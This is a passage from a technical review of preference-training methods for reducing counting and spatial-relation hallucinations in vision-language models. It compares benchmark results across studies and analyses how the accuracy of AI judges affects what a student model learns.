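The baseline is also a problem. Xiao and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but all four of their "before" scores on AMBER's description test match those that *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) lists for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's scores are different. If the chart by type also uses the smaller model as its baseline, some of the gain may come from comparing models of different sizes.

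That could matter a lot. In Qiu and colleagues' table, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has an F1 of 74.7 on AMBER's yes/no questions before preference training, and the larger one has 88.6. Ordinary DPO, using a different set of preference pairs, raised the smaller model's score to 83.9 but lowered the larger one's to 85.5. The chart may well use the correct baseline, but readers can't assume that it does.

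MMHal-Bench also gives scores by question type, and there the pattern was reversed for Qwen-VL-Chat, another open model that Xiao and colleagues trained with HSA-DPO. Its counting score fell from 3.0 to 2.67 out of 6, while its relation score rose from 2.75 to 3.0. With 12 questions per type, those changes amount to four points lost and three gained in total, when a single answer can be worth up to six. LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.92 on counting and 2.08 on relations after HSA-DPO. The appendix doesn't give its scores by type from before training, but Yu and colleagues list 1.75 and 2.17 for LLaVA-1.5 without HSA-DPO. None of these differences is good evidence of a change in either direction.

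### Why relations might have improved less

Xiao and colleagues suggest that relations improved little because the preference data contain few relationship errors and because such errors are harder to fix. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test the effect of varying the number of relationship errors in the training data. Of the 81 errors in their hand-labelled test set, 19 were relationship errors, almost as many as attribute errors, although they may have chosen the segments to cover every type. The detector could also have contributed to the shortage by missing relationship errors in the student's responses.

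The rubric makes it unlikely that relations improved little because relationship errors got low severity scores and therefore little weight. Slight errors in colour score 1, misplacing an object that is not the focus of the scene scores 2, and badly misrepresenting a key relationship scores 3, the same as inventing a central object. In the worked example that GPT-4 received, a tennis racket in the wrong hand scores 2. The rubric has no entry for wrong counts, so the scores GPT-4 usually gave them are unknown.

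Weighting by severity doesn't seem to have made much difference. With ordinary DPO on the same pairs, 6.7 percent of Object HalBench responses had an invented object, compared with 5.3 percent with the weighting. Scores by error type for the model trained with ordinary DPO would show whether the weighting limited improvement on relations. If it did, that model should improve more on them.

A later method bases severity on how hard an error is for the student model to recognise, instead of how much it matters to the scene. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, uses the same form of loss but has GPT-4V tag position and number errors separately. It then asks the student whether its own sentence contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the student recognises the error, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation,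 and 1.5 if it still does not. Each additional type of error raises the weight. In one example, the student writes that a child is sitting behind a woman when there are two children next to her. The sentence gets 2.25 because both number and position are wrong and the student recognises neither error. This should direct more training to persistent miscounts, though sentences with object errors still get an extra 20 percent.

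### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Models might also learn less from the pairs that teach relations because easier pairs dominate training. A response that invents an elephant is easy to tell from one that doesn't, but a relation error can change a single word, such as "left" to "right". Qiu and colleagues argue that models trained with DPO learn mostly from the easy pairs, and propose difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO) to correct this.

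They estimate a pair's difficulty in two ways. The first uses CLIP to measure how much better the chosen response matches the image than the rejected one does, and the second measures how much higher a probability LLaVA-1.5 assigns to the chosen response. A small gap means a hard pair. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 90 percent of a large set of pairs, split the rest into four groups by difficulty and tracked each group's scores. The harder groups scored lower than the easier ones throughout training, with little variation across three runs.

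DA-DPO turns the two gaps into a number $d$, between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, and multiplies the difference in scores by it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\bigl(d\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\bigr)$$

Oddly, this gives the easiest pairs up to twice as much influence as the hardest at the start of training, but their influence fades sooner. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value in the main experiments, an easy pair has less influence than a hard one once training has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one about 80-fold.

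On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucinated object only from 36.4 to 35.7 percent, while DA-DPO reduced it to 28.0 percent. Accuracy on SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, fell from 66.1 to 57.8 percent with DPO but only to 64.8 percent with DA-DPO.

Hard pairs are not necessarily the best to train on. Qiu and colleagues sorted the pairs by difficulty and trained a separate model on each quarter. When they measured difficulty with CLIP, 41.3 percent of Object HalBench responses had an invented object after training on the hardest quarter, compared with 52.7 percent for the easiest. When they used LLaVA's probabilities, the figures were 46.7 and 46.3 percent. They suspect that the hardest quarter includes bad labels, such as rejected responses that are correct. Pairs that differ only in a count or a position may be especially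 prone to mislabeling, because a judge can easily get them wrong.

Qiu and colleagues report no results by type of error, so they don't test whether easy pairs explain the weak gains in relations. The HSA-DPO results fit this explanation poorly. Changing "three" to "four" is about as subtle as changing "left" to "right", so if easy pairs were the main cause, the gains in number should have been weak too. A shortage of relationship errors fits the results better, provided that the gain in number is real.

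### The same pairs with a smaller student

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the 8,386 preference pairs released with HSA-DPO. They compared ordinary DPO, HSA-DPO and two variants in which other models checked the pairs first.

| After one pass through the data | Object HalBench responses with an invented object | POPE F1, adversarial | AMBER descriptions with a hallucinated object | AMBER coverage |
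|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.0% | 84.2 | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.7% | 83.9 | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| HSA-DPO | 38.0% | 83.9 | 25.1% | 50.0% |
| Checked pairs, no examples for the judges | 36.0% | 83.9 | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| Checked pairs, two examples for the judges | 40.3% | not available | 26.9% | 50.4% |

Object hallucination fell in every run but stayed far above the 5.3 percent reported in the original paper. The student model was smaller and trained for one pass instead of two, and the evaluation may also have differed. Severity weighting made no visible difference, since the two rates, 37.7 and 38.0 percent, are one response apart if the test has the usual 300. After training, the models answered yes slightly less often on POPE, whereas the larger model answered yes more often. Coverage fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points, so the models also described slightly less of what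 was in the images.

For the checked variants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini each received the image and both responses, and a pair passed if either model approved it. Of the 8,386 pairs, 7,818 passed. When Alqahtani and colleagues added two text-only examples to the instructions, 7,132 passed. The images and pairs were the same, so the net drop of 686 came from the change in the prompt.

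Neither example involves a count or a position. In the first, a child holds a red umbrella while a dog walks nearby, and the judge should approve a rewrite that drops the dog and the colour. In the second, the judge should reject a rewrite that replaces a bicycle with a motorcycle and adds a park. The first example reasonably teaches the judges to accept a rewrite that leaves out a doubtful detail, but a rewrite could also avoid a wrong number by leaving it out.

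LLaVA-1.5 then repaired the chosen responses in most of the rejected pairs, and GPT-4.1 mini approved 244 of these repairs without the examples and 746 with them. Stricter checking and more repairs did not produce a better model. These variants also used severity differently, as the margin by which the chosen response has to outscore the other response. With their settings, raising the severity from 1 to 3 increases the initial push toward the chosen response by less than 2 percent, so these variants test the checking and repairs more than they test severity.

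Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that they used one base model, did not repeat runs with different random seeds and had no people check the judges' verdicts. The checked variants differed in data, loss and number of pairs at once, so the cause of the small differences between them is unclear. The study also does not break down errors by category, so it does not replicate the gain in number reported in the original paper.

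## DPO on GPT-4V's preferences: scores by question type, with and without images

Xiao and colleagues did not say how much HSA-DPO improved counting. Exact scores by question type are available for a smaller model, before and after ordinary DPO on GPT-4V's preferences. Its counting score barely rose, and its score for spatial relations stayed the same. Changing the loss helped more with the same preference pairs, which suggests that bad labels were not the only problem.

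### What GPT-4V was asked to rate

The preferences come from *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a data set built from about 82,000 instructions and 67,000 images. For each instruction, at least four models drawn at random from a pool of 12 each wrote a response. The pool included LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V. GPT-4V, given the image, then rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher average rating was labeled as chosen, and tied pairs were dropped. This produced about 399,000 pairs, at a cost of $0.004 per instruction.

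Under the guidelines for visual faithfulness, GPT-4V had to check that the response matched the image and flag unsupported statements. The guidelines did not mention number or position. A wrong count could still lower the faithfulness rating, but that rating is only a third of the average. Suppose one response gives the right number of cups in a curt sentence and gets 5 for faithfulness and 3 for helpfulness. Another gives the wrong number in a fuller answer and gets 4 for faithfulness and 5 for helpfulness. If both get 5 for ethics, the response with the wrong count has the higher average, 4.67 to 4.33.

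The faithfulness ratings may not have measured faithfulness alone. They were distributed much like the helpfulness ratings, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V's assessment of helpfulness affected both. They also warn that GPT-4V may favour long but inaccurate responses.

*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, reports that people agreed with GPT-4V on 83.1 percent of 100 comparisons. The later version reports 76 percent agreement on 200 comparisons, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. Both figures measure agreement on overall quality, so they don't show how often GPT-4V noticed a wrong count or position.

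One of the published disagreements does involve a position. The question was whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. The chosen response denied it, while the rejected one placed the clock on the right side of the image. All the human annotators thought the rejected response was correct, but GPT-4V gave it 1 for faithfulness and the denial 5. Training on this pair teaches the student to deny a visible object and makes a correct position less likely.

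### Silkie improved, but not mainly on colours and positions

Silkie is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL-Chat after DPO on VLFeedback. DPO raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02 out of 6, or about 12 grade points over the 96 questions. The gain is slightly more impressive because the average answer also grew from 22 words to 27, and longer answers have more room for errors. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT gained about 0.3 points each from the same data. Li and colleagues do not break down any of these scores by question type.

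Li and colleagues break down the results on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions with separate tasks for count and position. Silkie's perception score rose from 1,439 to 1,540, with the clearest gains in reading text and recognising artworks. They conclude that training mainly improved such detailed perception and complex reasoning, "rather than basic visual understanding like recognizing colors and positions". They don't comment on counting.

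They also compared 1,400 of their pairs with 1,400 pairs based on human corrections of hallucinations. The human data reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but made the model worse at some other tasks. The GPT-4V data left the MMHal-Bench score about the same. Broad ratings of quality may therefore need many more pairs to correct specific errors.

### Where the improvement came from

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from this data set, using either ordinary DPO or mDPO, their version with two extra terms in the loss. The table gives the MMHal-Bench scores, with changes multiplied by the number of questions to give total grade points.

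| Question type | Before | After DPO | Points gained by DPO | After mDPO | Points gained by mDPO over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2.33 | 2.50 | +2 | 3.50 | +12 |
| Spatial relation | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 3.25 | +7 |
| Comparison | 2.17 | 1.42 | −9 | 2.00 | +7 |
| Attribute | 3.92 | 3.25 | −8 | 3.08 | −2 |
| Environment | 2.25 | 4.25 | +24 | 4.08 | −2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 1.50 | +8 | 4.17 | +32 |
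| Holistic description | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 2.17 | +5 |
| Other | 1.00 | 0.92 | −1 | 1.42 | +6 |
| All 96 questions | 2.11 | 2.28 | +16 | 2.96 | +65 |

Ordinary DPO's counting score rises by a total of two grade points across 12 questions, an average of 0.17 per question. A single answer moving from 2 to 4 would produce this gain. If the grades for individual questions have a standard deviation of about 2, the standard error is about 0.6 for each model's average and about 0.8 for the difference between them. The standard error of the difference may be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions. Even so, a change of 0.17 is negligible, and the data are compatible with a real gain or loss of a whole point.

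The environment questions, which ask for inferences about the setting, gained 24 points in total, while the other 84 questions lost 8, for a net gain of 16. Scores fell on comparison questions, which involve the attributes of several objects, and on questions about the attributes of single objects. Each of these drops is about one standard error, so they could be chance. But the overall rise from 2.11 to 2.28 is not evidence of broad improvement.

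Ordinary DPO may have done poorly partly because 10,000 pairs were too few. Li and colleagues trained Silkie on different fractions of VLFeedback and saw almost no benefit below a fifth of the data, which would be about 16,000 instructions. However, Wang and colleagues found that adding more pairs improved mDPO on Bunny but did not steadily improve ordinary DPO.

### Training with the images removed

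Wang and colleagues also trained Bunny with DPO after removing every image from the preference data, which left only the questions and the two responses to each. When they tested this model on MMHal-Bench with the images included, it scored about as well as the model trained with images, or slightly better.

This is possible because a student can reduce the DPO loss without learning anything about the picture. If the chosen responses tend to be better organised than the rejected ones, making organised responses more likely lowers the loss on nearly every pair, whatever the image shows. The correct count, however, depends on the image. If "three" is correct for half the images and "four" for the other half, training pushes a student without access to the images toward "three" on some pairs and "four" on others, and the pushes roughly cancel. That student can learn the preferred wording, and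 perhaps which numbers are common, but not how to count.

VLFeedback makes this shortcut especially easy because different models wrote the responses. GPT-4V's own responses received an average rating of 4.70, compared with 3.90 for Qwen-VL-Chat, so they probably won most of their comparisons, and a student could learn to prefer GPT-4V's style. RLAIF-V's pairs make this harder because the same student wrote both responses, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat their control on such pairs.

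The control has other limits. It matched a run that had gained only 16 grade points, so there was little improvement for the images to explain. Wang and colleagues report only the overall score for the model trained without images, and two models can have similar totals while getting different questions right. The result shows that this data set can produce the same overall score without images, but not that the model trained with images ignored them completely.

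But examples of the DPO-trained model's answers fit the suspicion. Bunny often accepted a false description in the question or made an educated guess instead of using the image. An educated guess for the number of chairs around a table, for example, would be four.

A later test found something similar with text. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, used preference data in which each prompt included a helpful caption as well as the image. They removed the caption and measured how much the model's preference for the chosen response weakened:

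$$\text{gain from context} = \bigl[s(y_w\mid x)-s(y_l\mid x)\bigr] - \bigl[s(y_w\mid x')-s(y_l\mid x')\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the full input, $x'$ is the input without the caption, and $s$ is the DPO score. For ordinary DPO and two variants, the differences clustered near zero. This shows that DPO can leave helpful context largely unused, but it is weaker evidence than the no-image control because the image was still there, and a model that can read the image may not need the caption. Models that gained more from the caption also hallucinated less.

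### Fewer invented objects, but more hallucinated answers

Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the same 10,000 pairs. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) later repeated the experiment with its own sample of the data and two additional models, the larger LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2. The CHAIRs figures in the table come from Object HalBench.

| Student | CHAIRs before | CHAIRs after DPO | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate before | Rate after DPO |
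|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 2024 run | 54.7% | 49.0% | 57% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 2025 run | 49.7% | 42.3% | 65% | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, 2025 run | 44.3% | 38.3% | 64% | 61% |
| Idefics2 8B, 2025 run | 6.3% | 6.0% | 43% | 45% |

In both runs with the smaller LLaVA-1.5, descriptions contained fewer invented objects, but more answers to questions contained hallucinations. Coverage on AMBER rose by over three points each time, so the drop in invented objects was not simply due to terser descriptions. The share of hallucinated answers rose from 57 to 65 percent in one run, or about eight more out of 96, and the second run had about four more. Neither increase is large enough to be convincing alone, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 did not show the same pattern. These runs have no scores by question type, so the extra errors may not involve counts or positions.

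Scores also depend on the evaluation. Before training, the 7B model had a hallucination rate of 57 percent in the first run and 65 percent in the second, a difference as large as the apparent harm from DPO in the first. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader, while Wang and colleagues used GPT-4. Other work has used different graders, such as GPT-4.1 mini in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026). Scores from different papers should therefore not be combined to measure the effect of training.

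Pesaran zadeh and colleagues give one example of a counting error that appeared after DPO. When asked to compare the tomatoes in a photograph, LLaVA-1.5 mentions three before this training, as do two versions trained with other losses. The version trained with ordinary DPO mentions four and gives false details of the fourth tomato's position, colour and texture. They chose this example to illustrate their own method's advantages, and it doesn't show how often DPO introduces such errors.

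### Two additions to the loss

mDPO tries to make the student use the image. Let $s(y\mid m)$ be the DPO score of response $y$ when the student sees image $m$, and let $m'$ be a random crop of less than 20 percent of that image. The loss on each pair is:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w\mid m)-s(y_l\mid m)\bigr)\;-\;\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w\mid m)-s(y_w\mid m')\bigr)\;-\;\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w\mid m)-\delta\bigr)$$

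The first term is ordinary DPO. The second, the image contrast, compares the same chosen response under two images. Better wording cannot reduce this term. If training makes the response twice as likely with both the full image and the crop, the two scores rise equally and the term stays at $\log 2$. The term falls only if the response becomes more dependent on the image.

The third term is the reward anchor. The ordinary DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the chosen response can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. For example, suppose "three cups" is the correct and chosen response, and its probability halves while that of "four cups" falls to an eighth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO term improves from 0.693 to 0.626, the same as if "three cups" had become four times as likely and "four cups" had stayed the same. The lost probability can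 go to "five cups" or "several cups". With $\delta = 0$, the value used in the experiments, the anchor term would rise from 0.693 to 0.728, which discourages the student from making "three cups" less likely.

The anchor and the image contrast worked much better together than separately. Bunny's overall MMHal-Bench score was 2.28 with ordinary DPO, 2.36 with only the anchor added, 2.50 with only the image contrast, and 2.96 with both. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 44.3 percent with ordinary DPO to 27.0 percent with mDPO.

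Half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from adversarial questions, which contain a false premise about the image. Counting accounted for 12 of the 65 points and spatial relations for 7. With the same rough standard error as before, the counting gain is about 1.2 standard errors and the spatial relation gain about 0.7. Both gains are encouraging, but either could be due to chance.

Both models trained on the same pairs, so if the gains are real, the labels were not the only obstacle to better counting. The labels may still have been poor. The image contrast does not use the rejected response, so it can benefit from a correct count in the chosen response even if the judge preferred that response for some other reason. It would also reinforce a wrong count in the chosen response.

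The image contrast is also a rather indirect way to teach counting. A crop of the desk photograph might show one cup and no laptop, so the student can learn that "Three cups stand to the left of a laptop" fits the full image better by noticing the missing laptop, without counting anything. Comparing a desk with three cups to an otherwise identical desk with four would test counting better. The choice of the second image seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead of a crop, 40.7 percent of Object HalBench responses had an invented object, compared with 27.0 percent for the crop. They think unrelated images are too easy to tell apart.

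Pesaran zadeh and colleagues made the contrast more specific by covering an important object in stages and training the model to assign the chosen response a higher probability as more of the object became visible. With the smaller LLaVA-1.5, this reduced CHAIRs to 24.3 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for their run of mDPO. The MMHal-Bench hallucination rate was 59 percent for both. Covering an object mainly teaches the model to tell whether the object is present, which may be why only CHAIRs, which measures invented objects, improved over mDPO.

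### Newer methods, tested by question type

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents AVES-DPO, a method in which LLaVA-1.5 corrects its own descriptions. Software first splits each description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors check the objects, and two Qwen3-VL models check the attributes and relations and settle any disagreement about objects. A verdict counts only if both models agree. LLaVA-1.5 then rewrites the description using these verdicts and adds detail, and the result goes through the checks again. The corrected description becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

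The checks cover 17 relations, including left and right, but no numbers. The 38 attributes are colours, materials, postures and conditions such as open or closed. The method also excludes scenes with several objects of the same kind, so it would leave out the desk photograph, which has three cups. If labels determine what improves, AVES-DPO should help with relations and do little for counting.

Lim and colleagues compare it with several other preference methods. Two of these, POVID and SENTINEL, have scores by question type on all three benchmarks in the table. POVID uses GPT-4V to insert errors into correct descriptions, and SENTINEL targets invented objects sentence by sentence. Each MME task has a maximum score of 200.

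| Student and training | MMHal-Bench counting | MMHal-Bench spatial relation | AMBER number | AMBER contact | MME count | MME position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.33 | 2.17 | 80.7% | 58.5% | 158.3 | 123.3 |
| 7B with POVID | 1.25 | 1.92 | 79.1% | 55.5% | 158.3 | 123.3 |
| 7B with SENTINEL | 1.08 | 1.92 | 82.9% | 48.7% | 158.3 | 133.3 |
| 7B with AVES-DPO | 0.83 | 2.75 | 81.0% | 66.6% | 153.3 | 123.3 |
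| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 1.58 | 1.92 | 84.8% | 63.0% | 153.3 | 120.0 |
| 13B with SENTINEL | 2.00 | 1.67 | 86.1% | 65.6% | 143.3 | 120.0 |
| 13B with AVES-DPO | 1.67 | 1.58 | 84.8% | 77.5% | 140.0 | 100.0 |

The smaller model's MMHal-Bench counting score fell with all three methods. With AVES-DPO, the counting score fell by 18 grade points over 12 questions, the largest fall in counting in any of these tables, while the relation score rose by seven. Lim and colleagues discuss the gains in attributes, comparison and relations but not the fall in counting.

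The three falls are not fully independent, because all are measured against the same untrained model. If that model was lucky on a few of the 12 questions, every trained version would seem to have got worse. This is quite possible, since the larger untrained model scored only 1.58. The trained versions of the larger model scored slightly higher than that, so the table does not show that preference training generally harms counting.

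On AMBER, which has many more questions than MMHal-Bench, the number scores changed by no more than about two points. The smaller model may have become worse at producing a number but not at checking one given in the question. Sampling error on MMHal-Bench explains the difference at least as well.

AVES-DPO improved scores on contact relations for both models, but not consistently on spatial ones. Scores on AMBER's contact questions rose by 8.1 points for the smaller model and 14.5 for the larger one. These are the largest gains on relations in the table, and they fit the training labels, which include relations such as "sitting on" and "leaning on". The MMHal-Bench score for spatial relations rose for the smaller model but fell for the larger one. The MME position score stayed the same for the smaller model and fell from 120 to 100 for the larger one.

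MME's count and position tasks each have only 60 questions about 30 images, and a single wrong answer can lower the score by five points, so the smaller model's drop in count score could come from one question. The larger model's losses are harder to dismiss, but they also extended beyond counts and positions, with its score for reading text falling from 132.5 to 72.5 after AVES-DPO. Lim and colleagues think the larger model became more conservative as it learned to avoid hallucinations.

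SENTINEL is the clearest example of object errors falling while relation errors rose. With the smaller LLaVA-1.5, it raised accuracy on AMBER's existence questions from 87.4 to 91.4 percent and cut CHAIRs from 51.4 to 12.6 percent, but accuracy on the contact questions fell from 58.5 to 48.7 percent.

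## What judges get wrong, and what their errors do to training

When counts or positions fail to improve, the judge is an obvious possible cause, because a judge that can't tell three cups from four can't train the student to do so. On pairs of responses that differ only in the count, DPO pushes the student in the right direction as long as the judge is right more often than wrong. But real pairs differ in many other ways, and tests of judges rarely score counts or positions separately.

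### Pairs chosen because small models fail them

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests models as judges on 1,250 pairs of responses, each with a known better response. Of these pairs, 318 come from exam and mathematics questions and 932 from existing preference data, including VLFeedback and the RLAIF-V pairs. Four small models, among them LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, judged every pair in the preference data three times with the order of the responses shuffled. Li and colleagues kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong by majority vote. People then removed pairs with wrong or debatable labels and tagged most of the rest by type of error.

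The tags cover 531 errors about whether an object exists, 69 about attributes, 60 about counting and 51 of other kinds. Another 184 are recognition errors, which include errors about position as well as text, scenes and faces. Existence errors may have been the most common in the source data, so their large number doesn't show that judges are worst at existence.

Li and colleagues conclude that basic perception limits judges more than reasoning does. GPT-4o mini misjudged 67.9 percent of the existence pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9 percent of the recognition pairs and 74.1 percent of the counting pairs, while its 72-billion-parameter version misjudged 55.9 percent of the counting pairs. The average error rate on the exam and mathematics questions was lower, at 41.8 percent.

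The filter makes that comparison unfair. It kept pairs that small models had failed, but it wasn't applied to the exam and mathematics pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of those small models, so its high error rates are largely a result of the selection. The larger version's counting score is within one standard error of chance. Judges also did badly on existence, so the benchmark doesn't show that they miss counting errors more often than invented objects. When Li and colleagues sampled pairs at random instead, Gemini judges were right more than 95 percent of the time.

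The benchmark shows that models share mistakes. GPT-4o mini was not used in the filtering, yet it scored below chance on existence pairs that four other models had failed. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it should have scored about as well as it did on ordinary pairs.

More recent judges do better on the same pairs. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score responses, gets 73.0 percent right overall, compared with 65.8 percent for GPT-4o. On the pairs drawn from hallucination data, Skywork-VL-Reward gets 79.8 percent right and GPT-4o gets 67.6 percent.

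### Judges on planted errors

A cleaner test takes a correct response, changes one visual detail and checks whether the judge scores the original higher. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with details such as colour, count and position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to score the correct response higher in 30.5 percent of cases, and Flex-Judge, a model of the same size built for judging, failed in 23.5 percent. Both did better when the altered response also contained faulty reasoning, presumably because they could then reject it from the text alone.

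Park and colleagues also asked the judges about the altered detail directly. In more than half of the cases where a judge had not preferred the correct response, it answered the direct question correctly. Splitting responses into separate questions, as RLAIF-V does, might prevent many of these failures, but it would not help where the judge also got the direct question wrong. The results pool all types of detail, so they don't show whether counts or positions are harder than colours.

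In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with leading models from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the correct answers and planted the errors, and people checked them. When scoring a single response, a judge fails if the error leaves its score unchanged. When comparing two responses, it fails unless it picks the correct one, so ties count as failures.

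| Planted errors that the judge failed to penalise | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one response, plain prompt | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Scoring one response, listed criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Comparing two responses, plain prompt | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Comparing two responses, listed criteria | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |

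Comparison is clearly better than separate scoring, and these judges choose correctly in at least 77 percent of comparisons. More reasoning did not reliably help and generally made comparisons slightly worse. But when two responses were equally good, the judges rarely called them equal, doing so less than a fifth of the time with the plain prompt. If two responses contain the same wrong count, such a judge will usually still pick one for some other reason.

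The planted errors include 90 swapped positions, 83 invented details and 86 wrong numbers, but Khan and colleagues report results only by broader category. One category combines swapped positions with invented details, and another combines miscounted dogs with percentages misread from charts. Khan and colleagues warn that judges with these blind spots could reinforce errors in training, but they did not test this by training a student model.

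### Tests that separate positions or counts

*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested position separately. GPT-4o inserted errors into long worked answers to questions about images, and each judge had to mark the faulty steps. The scores below are a version of F1 that gives extra weight to whichever kind of step, faulty or sound, is less common.

| F1 for marking faulty steps | Objects (946 items) | Attributes (944) | Numbers and symbols (659) | Spatial relations (126) |
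|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models under 10 billion parameters, average | 22.8% | 23.3% | 35.6% | 20.4% |
| Open models of 10 to 40 billion, average | 42.6% | 39.8% | 49.4% | 26.0% |
| Open models over 40 billion, average | 44.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 62.8% | 63.4% | 40.8% |

Spatial errors have the lowest score in every row, and larger models improve much less on them than on objects. This is the best evidence that judges miss wrong positions more often than invented objects, but F1 also depends on how common faulty steps are. Suppose a judge catches 70 percent of faulty steps and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Its F1 on the faulty steps is 72 percent if three steps in ten are faulty, but only 54 percent if one in ten is. The spatial task could score lower partly because a smaller share of its steps are faulty.

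Ruan and colleagues planted wrong figures and symbols in calculations. A judge can often catch those without looking at the image, so the higher scores for numbers don't mean that judges can count objects.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes some pairs that differ only in a number, such as an object count. The best overall score, 72 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doesn't show how well judges handle these pairs, because it also covers tasks such as writing code and spotting hateful memes. *MJ1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 score between 70 and 76 percent on the benchmark's successor, but these scores don't separate counting either.

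*CDH-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about images that defy common sense, gives a rough idea of how well a recent model could check counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 96 percent of the yes/no questions about counts and 90 percent of those about relations, but only 79 and 82 percent of the multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of image. Checking a number may therefore be easier than finding it, which would favour judges that ask about one claim at a time. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the yes/no questions overall, with 64 percent correct, compared with 93 percent on images that fit common sense. A judge with that weakness could consistently prefer answers that give the usual number of objects over answers that give the actual number.

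### From the judge's accuracy to the student's odds

How accurate does a judge need to be? Suppose two responses are identical except that one, $c$, says "three cups", which is correct, and the other, $e$, says "four cups". The judge marks $c$ as chosen with probability $a$ and $e$ with probability $1-a$. Write $m = s(c) - s(e)$ for the difference between their DPO scores. The average loss is then

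$$L(m) = -a\log\sigma(m) - (1-a)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - a.$$

At the start of training, $m = 0$ and $\sigma(m) = 1/2$, so the slope is $-(2a-1)/2$. The first training step is therefore proportional to $2a-1$. It favours the correct count if $a$ is above one half and the wrong count if $a$ is below it.

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = a$, or $m = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Each score is $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the response has become, so $m/\beta$ is the log of the change in the odds of $c$ over $e$. If the student is free to give every response any probability, training ends with

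$$\frac{\text{odds of } c \text{ over } e \text{ after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table uses $\beta = 0.1$, so the exponent is 10. In the last column, the student initially outputs "three" 10 percent of the time and "four" 90 percent.

| Judge's accuracy $a$ | First step, relative to a perfect judge | Odds of the correct count at the optimum | How often the student then says "three" |
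|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Multiplied by about 6 trillion | Almost always |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | Multiplied by 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 0 | Unchanged | 10% |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | Divided by 7.4 | 1.5% |

When $\beta$ is small, training greatly magnifies a slight preference in the labels. With $\beta = 0.5$, a judge that is right 55 percent of the time would multiply the odds of the correct count by only 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 69.5 percent accuracy in Park and colleagues' test would multiply them by nearly 3,800, if that accuracy also held for counts. In theory, then, even a mediocre judge could correct most wrong counts.

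### Corrected, left alone or strengthened

Training corrects an error when the labels favour the right response often enough to make it clearly more likely than the wrong one. With a judge that is right 55 percent of the time, the student in the table outputs "three" far more often than before, but it still outputs "four" slightly more than half the time. A benchmark that records only the student's most likely answer would show no improvement.

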